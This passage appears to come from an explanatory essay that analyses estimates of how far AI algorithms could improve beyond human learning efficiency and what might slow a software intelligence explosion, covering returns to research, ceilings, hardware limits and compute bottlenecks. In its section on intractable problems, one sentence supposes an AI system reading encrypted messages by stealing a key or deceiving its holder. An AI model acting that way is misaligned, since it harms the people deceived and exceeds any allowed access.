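| 1 | about 47,000-fold |
| 1,000 | about 200-fold |
| 1,000,000 | about 2.5-fold |

With a million tokens per second, an adult would have ten tokens per synapse, which is close to the rule for models.

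The rule also gives the best use of a fixed amount of computation when data are plentiful, whereas brains evolved to learn from a fixed amount of experience. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with a fixed amount of text, the best ensemble they trained had 35 parameters per token, about 700 times as many as the rule recommends. A very large brain may likewise be a good way to learn from little experience. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* similarly proposes that very large networks trained in big steps on small, varied datasets would generalise as people do, but its author considers the idea unlikely to be right.

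If so, the brain uses extra computation to make good use of its data. AI developers, who have far more text than anyone could read, could do the opposite and save computation by training smaller networks on more data. How much they could save relative to the brain is unknown. Children can recover remarkably well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain early in life, which is the one piece of direct evidence the essay mentions that the brain has spare capacity. But if half a brain is enough, the saving is about twofold, not 30,000-fold.

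## How much room for improvement do forecasters estimate?

The brain may learn with less computation than today's training methods, but the best possible algorithm could be far more efficient than the brain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software of the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. They get this figure by adding the distance from that system to human learning and the distance from human learning to the limit.

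### From automated research to human learning

Davidson and Houlden assume that training such a system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which they say is a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest laboratory to be able to use by the end of the decade. The usual estimate for a human lifetime is about 10²⁴ FLOP, so training the system takes 10,000 times as much computation, or 4 OOMs more.

This ratio measures efficiency only if the system and the person end up equally capable. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that each FLOP is as useful for research in the running system as in an expert's brain. The assumption fits their definition of full automation, in which an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast and so do 900 times as much thinking in total. A company that can perform 10²¹ FLOP a second has the computing power of a million brains at 10¹⁵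 FLOP a second each. If it employs 1,000 researchers, that is 1,000 brains per researcher, close to the 900 in the definition. The figures are consistent, but nobody has measured how much computation it takes to train a system that can automate AI research.

The gap, in OOMs, depends on the training run and on the brain:

| Training computation | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP a second | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
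|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest published estimate) | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (Davidson and Houlden) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP (Forethought, for GPT-6) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty about both quantities. But uncertainty about the brain alone produces that range, as the middle row shows. Including the other two training figures widens it to 0.7 to 7 OOMs.

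Using the largest published estimate of training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lowers the central figure from 4 to 2.7 OOMs. If the other figures stay the same, the total distance to the limit becomes 4.7 to 14.7 OOMs. This assumes that a model trained with that much compute can already do the work of human researchers. If it can't, the 2.7 OOM figure understates how inefficient its training was, because a person can do more than the model after using less compute.

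The distance also depends on when developers automate research. If better algorithms let them do it with a smaller training run, they will already have used up some of the room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden add 3 OOMs when they start their calculation from the AI of 2025, which makes the distance 9 to 19 OOMs. They base the addition on past growth in training efficiency of about half an OOM a year, plus some acceleration as AI systems begin to help with research.

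### From human learning to the limit

For the second distance, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning. Three concern data and four concern the learning algorithm.

The largest estimated gain, 10- to 100,000-fold, comes from the argument that the brain sees too little data for its size. The Chinchilla formula gives a saving near the top of that range if each second of life counts as one data point, but less than 10-fold if each second counts as a million tokens.

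The second factor is that little of what people learn is relevant to their work. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study of the subject, and has also spent time on subjects such as poetry and history. An AI system could study relevant material around the clock, which gives a gain of at least threefold and perhaps tenfold. This estimate assumes that the expert's other hours contribute nothing, but sleep and general experience may help people learn to do research.

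Even relevant material could be much better. People learn faster when an outstanding teacher has carefully prepared the material, and AI systems could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman work. Davidson and Houlden estimate this gain at 3- to 300-fold. Patel and Han found a gain within this range when newer text collections reduced the computation their small models needed by a factor of 12. However, they measured it against older web text, while Davidson and Houlden's estimate is relative to a human education.

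The first algorithmic factor, freedom from biological constraints, accounts for an estimated 3- to 100-fold improvement. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and it cannot use the same weights in several places at once, as transformers do. Its synapses change in response to local activity, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the final error. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that chips have their own constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. The brain also has an advantage because evolution developed its hardware and software together, which developers working with fixed chips cannot do.

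Differences between people suggest room for another 3- to 10-fold improvement. Combining the best existing mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime would add about 30 points, so a gain of 100 points would take 3.3 doublings, or about ten times the computation. This conversion is rough, and IQ scores that high have no clear meaning because the scale ranks people against one another.

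Better learning rules might add a further 3- to 30-fold improvement in efficiency. Evolution searches blindly and can get stuck with poor designs. One nerve in the giraffe, for example, runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm also has to fit into the genome, while an AI system could write a far longer one or build knowledge directly into the program. The option of building in knowledge makes the upper end of the range hard to justify, because a program with enough of it would need no training.

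The last factor is coordination. People share ideas through language, which is slow and imprecise, whereas copies of an AI system could exchange internal activations directly. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 3- to 10-fold gain from better coordination, but this is a gain in what a large team can achieve, not in how efficiently one system learns.

| Improvement on human learning | Gain | OOMs | Main basis |
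|---|---|---|---|
| More data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Scaling law for language models |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Hours spent studying |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Judgement |
| No biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Judgement |
| Human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rough conversion from IQ |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Judgement |
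| Coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Judgement |
| All seven | 7,290 to 9 × 10¹³ | about 4 to 14 | |

Only the first factor starts from detailed measurements, and they are measurements of language models, not of brains.

Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper end from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and they suspect that they counted some gains twice. Some of the gains do overlap. A perfectly designed course is both more relevant and better than ordinary experience, and replacing local changes at synapses with gradient descent both removes a biological constraint and improves the learning rule. But they did not calculate the size of the cut from such overlaps. Their original text gave the sum as 12 OOMs. When a reader pointed out that the factors add up to 14, they corrected the sum and left the upper end at 10.

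The extremes are unlikely if the factors are independent, because all seven would have to be at the bottom or the top of their ranges together. If every value within each range is also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs. That makes a limit of 10 look less arbitrary. But the same people judged most of the factors, so if they were too cautious or too generous about one, they probably made the same mistake with others.

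Adding 2 to 6 OOMs for the first distance and 4 to 10 for the second gives the total of 6 to 16.

Forethought estimated about 12 OOMs of room for improvement in a March 2025 research note that it described as rough. The note assumes 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6, which puts the efficiency of human learning 5 OOMs away. It adds Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs to get a range of 9 to 15, and takes the middle. The two estimates are therefore not independent. Their midpoints, 12 and 11, differ only because Forethought assumed a training run ten times as large.

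### More capability or less computation

A gain of 16 orders of magnitude could mean a far more capable system from the same training computation, or an equally capable system from 10¹⁶ times less computation. Davidson and Houlden mean only the first. They think the possible reduction in computation could be much smaller because it reaches hard limits sooner.

Dividing their figure of 10²⁸ FLOP by 10¹⁶ leaves 10¹² FLOP, which is what a model with 500 billion parameters uses to process a single token. Nobody expects to train an AI researcher with so little. Even the second distance alone would be implausible if it meant less computation, because ten OOMs below a human lifetime is 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a tenth of a second of brain activity.

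Reading the limit as greater capability avoids this absurdity but requires another assumption, that the efficient method keeps its advantage when it gets 10,000 times as much computation. If the usual estimate is right, the brain shows that a person's abilities are possible with about 10²⁴ FLOP. No brain has ever used 10²⁸ FLOP, so we don't know what an equally efficient learner could do with that much. Whether the advantage would hold is uncertain, because the size of past gains has often depended on scale.

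The argument that the brain has too little data has the same gap. It compares the computation needed for equal performance, but doesn't show how much better a system with as much computation as the brain could perform if it had the ideal balance of size and data.

Davidson and Houlden point out that their range far exceeds any gain on record. They cite Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and report that Epoch AI found no gain much larger than this over any period. But that finding concerns reductions in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. After a reader raised this point, Davidson agreed that the record was weaker evidence against a high limit than he had thought. He knew of no data on how much ability had improved for a fixed amount of computation. Researchers could collect some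 by training the best model they can with the computation used for GPT-2, then using scaling curves from GPT-2's time to estimate how much computation an equally good model would have needed then.

### From orders of magnitude to years

Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden therefore count each order of magnitude (OOM) as one year of AI progress, so 6 to 16 OOMs equal 6 to 16 years. These years measure the amount of progress, not how long it would take. They assume that software has contributed half of recent progress, so software alone would need 12 to 32 years to make that much progress at its recent pace. If AI systems sped up the research, it could take much less time.

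The conversion depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that differ widely. If physical computation grows fourfold a year, the distance of 6 to 16 OOMs corresponds to the following amounts of progress:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years of progress to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 6.3-fold | 7.5 to 20 |
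| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 12-fold | 5.6 to 15 |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's recent guess) | 40-fold | 3.7 to 10 |

Faster past progress makes the same distance worth fewer years, because each year has then covered more of it.

Even the low end of the range would allow a large change. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that 6 OOMs of effective compute might be enough to run 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and also significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden use his figures to compare that gain in capability with differences between people:

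1. They take the median technical employee of a leading AI company to be about the 1,000th best in the world. Moving from the median to the top is then an improvement of 3 OOMs in rank.
2. Greenblatt guesses that the gain in capability from 6 OOMs of effective compute would be as large as 8 OOMs of improvement in rank.
3. Eight divided by three is about 2.7, so if the systems start at the level of a top expert, they would end up nearly three times as far above that expert as the expert is above the median employee.

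The second step extends a ranking of people to systems better than any person, so it cannot be tested with human data. The calculation also assumes that more effective compute will keep improving capability as it has so far. Davidson and Houlden note that improvement could be slower if developers have to spend much of their computation on producing good training data, or faster if they find methods that improve more quickly with scale than today's do.

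### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why better data could make learning 300 times as efficient but not 3,000 or three million times. Known physical limits hardly help answer this, because the minimum energy for erasing a bit restricts how many operations an ordinary computer can perform per joule, but not how much a learner can achieve with each operation.

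Davidson largely accepted the criticism. He had asked various people how learning might become more efficient than in the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then asked others to review the results. He called the figure for better learning rules especially ungrounded. It covers all the improvements that nobody had listed separately, and he included it after a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist. Leaving it out would have biased the total downwards.

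The reader also argued that probability distributions and thousands of simulated outcomes make guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that the underlying model is only four lines long, and that stating the assumptions precisely lets others replace them with their own. He also maintained that the estimates contain some information, since the conversations might have produced no large improvements on the brain but in fact produced several. That is a reason to think the limit lies above the brain, but not a reason to think it lies 10 OOMs above rather than 5 or 20.

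Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is wider than the range in the paper. When another reader argued for a higher upper end, he tested a limit 16 OOMs above the brain instead of 10. He considered 16 reasonable to use, though it seemed too high to him. Using it would extend the total range to 6–22 OOMs.

The same reader doubted that 14 OOMs was extreme, because the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors had more room to improve because they started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. He instead compared the brain's energy efficiency with a physical limit on ordinary computers. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 20 watts gets about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, while the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹, nearly 6 OOMs higher. So evolution can leave many OOMs of room for improvement in energy efficiency, but the comparison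 doesn't show that it left as much in learning.

Another objection concerns the source of the data. The three data factors account for 2 to 8.5 of the 4 to 14 OOMs. Much of the recent progress in AI came from training on text that people had already written, and even very capable AI researchers cannot find another body of text as large as the internet. Davidson considers the treatment of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. He expects AI systems to generate their own data, for instance by performing tasks in simulated environments, and thinks this data could teach practical skills much better than web pages do. But generating it takes computation, which is not subtracted in the seven factors.

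### Other estimates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also includes a ceiling. In the last stage it models, AI systems improve themselves until they level off at "the limits of intelligence". It focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It reports that the limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on the time it takes to reach superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. The small effect of the limits therefore reflects an assumption that the ceiling is well above that level, and isn't independent evidence that it is.

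The model's creators extrapolate from benchmarks to estimate how much effective compute human-level AI will require. They think that forecasts based on the brain have held up surprisingly well, but that benchmark trends now provide better evidence. Extrapolation avoids the uncertain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but it can't replace the brain in Davidson and Houlden's estimate, because a benchmark trend doesn't show where it will end. One of the creators thinks that progress in data efficiency so far may be only a small fraction of the way to human level, and that AI could plausibly reach that level within a few years.

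Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less progress, doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. They may not disagree with the higher estimates about the limit, because progress could stall at that point if researchers lack the computation for experiments, even if a much better algorithm exists.

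*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, argues that the limit on algorithmic efficiency will stop algorithms from improving exponentially. It attributes past gains partly to early machine learning researchers having paid little attention to efficiency, since they were usually not professional software engineers. If so, the easy savings may soon run out. But the post's example of past progress is OpenAI's 2020 result, which counts the operations needed for training. Badly written code mostly slows each operation rather than adding operations, so better code would explain little of that gain.

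Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates how much computation it would take to automate high-quality reasoning by training a large model to imitate human reasoning. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, since a more efficient method may exist, but thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if today's kind of language model remains dominant. To allow for this, the Interactive Model moves its estimates two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so that 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. A few OOMs is much less than Davidson and Houlden's 6 to 16, but the two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI's covers only reductions in the computation needed for a fixed ability, within the current approach to AI.

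## Would a ceiling on algorithms bound AI progress?

Even if the limit on software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, AI progress could slow long before software reaches it. Progress could also continue after software reaches the limit if developers built more or better hardware. Researchers study these possibilities with growth models in which AI systems do AI research, so each improvement changes how soon the next one arrives.

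### Returns to research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden describe how much software gains from research with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI system on the same hardware.

Once AI systems do the research, better software also means more research. Suppose researchers have done 100 units of research so far, AI systems now do 10 units a month, and this rate doubles whenever software doubles. The next three doublings then take:

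| r | Units of research | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41, 59, 83 | 4.1, 2.9, 2.1 |
| 1 | 100, 200, 400 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 0.5 | 300, 1,200, 4,800 | 30, 60, 120 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 14 months, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by lowering r by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

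They estimate r in several steps:

1. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of image classifiers doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers.
2. Higher training efficiency also makes models more capable, which Davidson and Houlden count as doubling r to 2.8. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
3. They lower it to 3 because computation for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware.
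4. They subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that developers will find before AI systems take over the research. This leaves 1.2.

Only the first figure is a direct measurement of returns, and it comes from image classifiers. The last step also relies on a guess that the limit is about 10 orders of magnitude away, so the uncertain ceiling affects the starting value of r as well as its later decline. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the starting value.

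### Where the slowdown begins

If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 OOMs away, r after x OOMs of improvement is 1.2 × (1 − x/11). It passes 1 when x is 11/6, or about 1.8 OOMs. Progress therefore begins to slow after software has become about 70 times better, with more than 9 OOMs still to go. Other values change the turning point considerably:

| Starting r | Limit at 6 OOMs | Limit at 11 OOMs | Limit at 16 OOMs |
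|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | slows from the start | slows from the start | slows from the start |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

The early slowdown follows from the assumption that r falls steadily. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far from the limit, because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of it.

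With their median values, the feedback loop adds little speed. Doubling the amount of AI labour raises the pace of research by only 23 per cent, because parallel researchers duplicate each other's work and the supply of experiments is fixed. The pace rises to at most about 30 per cent above its starting level, and falls back to the starting level after about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

In the median case, most of the acceleration comes from the initial speed-up when AI systems take over the research. Davidson and Houlden expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At eight times the previous pace, one year brings eight years of software progress. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, this counts as four years of AI progress.

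They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. The probability that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year was about 60 per cent. For more than ten years of progress, it was about 20 per cent. A ceiling matters more for the second figure, because software must improve by more than 10 OOMs to produce that much progress. Thirty years of progress in one year would take 30 OOMs, far above their highest limit.

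The second figure is also less stable. In a variant where AI systems speed up research gradually, r starts at a median of 1.7 and the limit is 14 OOMs away. The probability of more than ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32 per cent, while the probability of more than three years barely changes.

### Which ceiling?

Davidson and Houlden's limit is the best that software could do on fixed hardware, but AI systems could stop improving well below or well above it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of ceiling. Some of them would give way if developers changed their methods or obtained more resources:

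| Ceiling | Example | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | An ideal reasoner must still do experiments | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star | More matter and energy |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip falls short of physical limits | A different type of chip |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network wastes some computation | A different type of algorithm |
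| Training data | Nobody has written down some practical skills | New data |
| Starting system | An AI system cannot find the improvements it needs | Better researchers, human or artificial |

Two software intelligence explosions could therefore stop at different levels if they began with different systems.

Whether a system has reached a ceiling can depend on how its performance is measured. If it improves from one mistake in 1,000 tasks to one in a million, its accuracy rises from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent and can hardly rise further. But the average number of tasks between mistakes grows a thousandfold, and that number has no upper limit. Even perfect accuracy on these tasks would not mean that the system could do harder ones.

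### The time each cycle takes

A minimum time per improvement cycle could limit the rate of growth before any of these ceilings stopped it. An AI system cannot work on the generation after next until someone has designed, trained and tested the next one.

Forethought illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed after two years, and AI systems running on them do the research for the next doubling. These systems work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

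Now suppose that making a new generation of chips always takes at least a month. The first five doublings take almost 3.9 years. After that, speed doubles every month, which is a constant rate of about 4,100-fold a year. Speed can't become infinite in a finite time, because any finite period contains a finite number of cycles and each cycle makes only a finite improvement.

An AI system can rewrite the program that manages its tools in seconds, whereas a new pretraining method takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. But the fastest improvement cycles improve only a small part of the system, so Forethought expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

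Forethought considers four phases of progress plausible. Progress first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Its growth rate then rises as AI systems shorten the cycle, until the cycle reaches its minimum length. After that, progress is exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off near a ceiling.

How long the third phase lasts depends on how much each cycle achieves. If a cycle takes three months and doubles efficiency, 11 OOMs take about nine years. If each three-month cycle increases efficiency tenfold, 11 OOMs take less than three years. Nobody has measured the cycle length or the gain per cycle for AI systems that do all their own research.

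*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar cap with a separate model. The model compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. If the ratio of the two, R, is above 1, a small gain produces a larger one in the next cycle. But the growth rate of this additional progress cannot exceed ln R divided by the length of the cycle, however much research is going on. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the additional progress can double no faster than every six months.

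In Burtsev's model too, R provably falls below 1, ending the self-reinforcing phase, before progress reaches a finite frontier. The proof assumes that improvements become harder without limit near the frontier while AI's help with research stays bounded.

### Room for better and more hardware

If software stopped improving, effective compute would still grow with physical computation. If software accounts for half of recent progress, reaching its limit would halve the pace. Developers with more hardware could also use algorithms that help only at larger scales, which would raise the limit on software.

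In a March 2025 research note, Forethought estimates how much hardware could improve. Its figure for chips is based on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer gave in 1961 as Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times ln 2.

1. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, which Forethought rounds down to 3 × 10²⁰.
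2. A floating-point operation on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought assumes 10, to allow for intermediate steps.
3. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ by 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

Current chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the limit is about 6.5 orders of magnitude away. Epoch AI estimates that today's chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, or slightly more than 2 orders of magnitude. Closing the rest of the gap would require a different technology. In principle, a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could exceed the limit.

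Developers could also run more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that their share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI chips 300,000-fold, or by about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add about 9 more.

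Adding Forethought's 12 OOMs for software brings the total to 23 OOMs using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the sun's energy. Software accounts for about half of the first total. These totals are physical limits, not forecasts of what will be built. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If investment and energy supply could sustain that rate, the 11 OOMs of hardware room on Earth would last about 21 years.

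### Would intractable problems stop a capable system?

More computation helps little with some problems. If the best algorithm for a problem takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of n bits, all 32 OOMs would lengthen the largest solvable input by only about 106 bits. Assuming that P differs from NP, many useful problems, such as planning delivery routes and scheduling factories, appear to be this hard in the worst case. But a capable system could often avoid the difficulty by accepting an approximate answer or exploiting easier cases.

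Approximation can help, for example, in finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Suppose the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour. A computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. Following each road in this network twice, but going directly to the next unvisited city instead of revisiting one, gives a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. This is because the shortest tour with one road removed still connects all the cities, so it cannot be shorter than the network. Better methods usually come much closer. The 2003 tour of Sweden, for example, was within 0.01 per cent of the lower bound proved that year.

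Approximation has proven limits too. If every clause of a logical formula joins three different variables with "or", setting each variable to true or false at random satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to exceed seven eighths by any fixed margin, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

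But such guarantees must cover the hardest inputs, and typical inputs may be much easier. One example is the problem of dividing 100 whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide them, and no known method is fast in every case when the numbers are very long. If no number exceeds 1,000, though, no total can exceed 100,000, so a program can go through the numbers one by one and update a list of the totals it can reach, which takes at most about 10 million steps.

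Some problems are hard even in typical cases. Cryptographers design codes so that almost every key is hard to find, and there may be no better algorithm for finding keys than the ones already known. An AI system might still read the encrypted messages by stealing a key or deceiving the person who holds it.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict for a different reason, a lack of information. One simple chaotic system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops any whole part. Each step removes the number's first binary digit. Given only the first 30 binary digits of the starting value, no algorithm can predict anything about the result after 30 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

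Errors in weather forecasts also grow until the forecasts are useless, so better software cannot predict the weather on a given afternoon months ahead. It could still predict average temperatures, or measure the weather often and correct its plans. Forethought adds that the behaviour of other agents may be just as hard to predict, and that an ideal player can still lose a game whose rules favour the opponent.

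People face all these limits too, so they do not keep AI close to the human level. Chess programs beat every human player without solving chess. Intractability restricts which tasks any system can do perfectly, and it could matter most where an approximate answer is worthless, as in breaking a code.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Progress could stall for more ordinary reasons before software reached any of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computation. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results into one score, and their calculation amounts to this:

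1. One more ECI point corresponds to a gain of about 15 per cent in training efficiency.
2. Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Keeping efficiency growing at the same rate therefore takes about 15 per cent more effort for every 15 per cent gain.
3. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional ECI point must make AI research more than 15 per cent more productive.

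Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. At 15 per cent per point, the engineers would have become roughly ten times as productive.

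This calculation suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the result is sensitive to its inputs. If training efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect has recently been growing. On the other hand, a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point.

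### Limits that may bind before the ceiling

People may remain necessary for part of the work. If they must do a tenth of a project, even infinitely fast AI systems can speed it up at most tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology: more AI research from the same computation, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. Removing a human bottleneck requires more capable AI systems, not just more efficient ones. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments.

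A shortage of computing power may be more serious, because AI researchers test ideas by training models, and fixed hardware can run only so many tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an objection by Epoch AI that if research needs both ideas and experiments, a software-driven acceleration can last only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI also says that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both.

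*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure this and reaches opposite results with two models. In the first, researchers and computation are good substitutes, so AI labour could make up for a lack of hardware. The second accounts for the fact that the largest experiments need more and more computation. In that model, researchers can replace almost none of the computation, so a thousand times as many researchers would achieve little without more hardware. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and the data on spending and wages are too limited to settle that question.

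Critics of the pessimistic result point out that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. They also doubt that a formula fitted to today's mix of labour and computation holds for very different mixes. The same reasoning would imply that modern chips could speed up AI research only about fourfold at a company whose only computer was a person with an abacus. This example shows that the formula can fail at extreme values, but it doesn't show that AI research could do without large experiments.

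A shortage of computation for training could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation, T, times the quality of algorithms, A, but raising A above T brings no benefit. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 changes nothing unless T also grows. However, they add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because training runs kept growing, and that with fixed hardware, researchers might look for better small-scale methods.

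An acceleration could also end early if progress is uneven. If two steps each take half of the computation, making one of them 1,000 times as efficient cuts the total by just under half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. In one experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while paying people continued to bring results. This is evidence about current agents on one task, and more capable agents might find the harder improvements.

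Data may be another constraint once the gains from filtering web text run out. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design the tasks that later models practise on, which would make this part of data production easier to automate. AI may also improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, without becoming equally good at work that isn't.

In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose". They list shortages of data, experiments and computation as reasons an acceleration might not last. But they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
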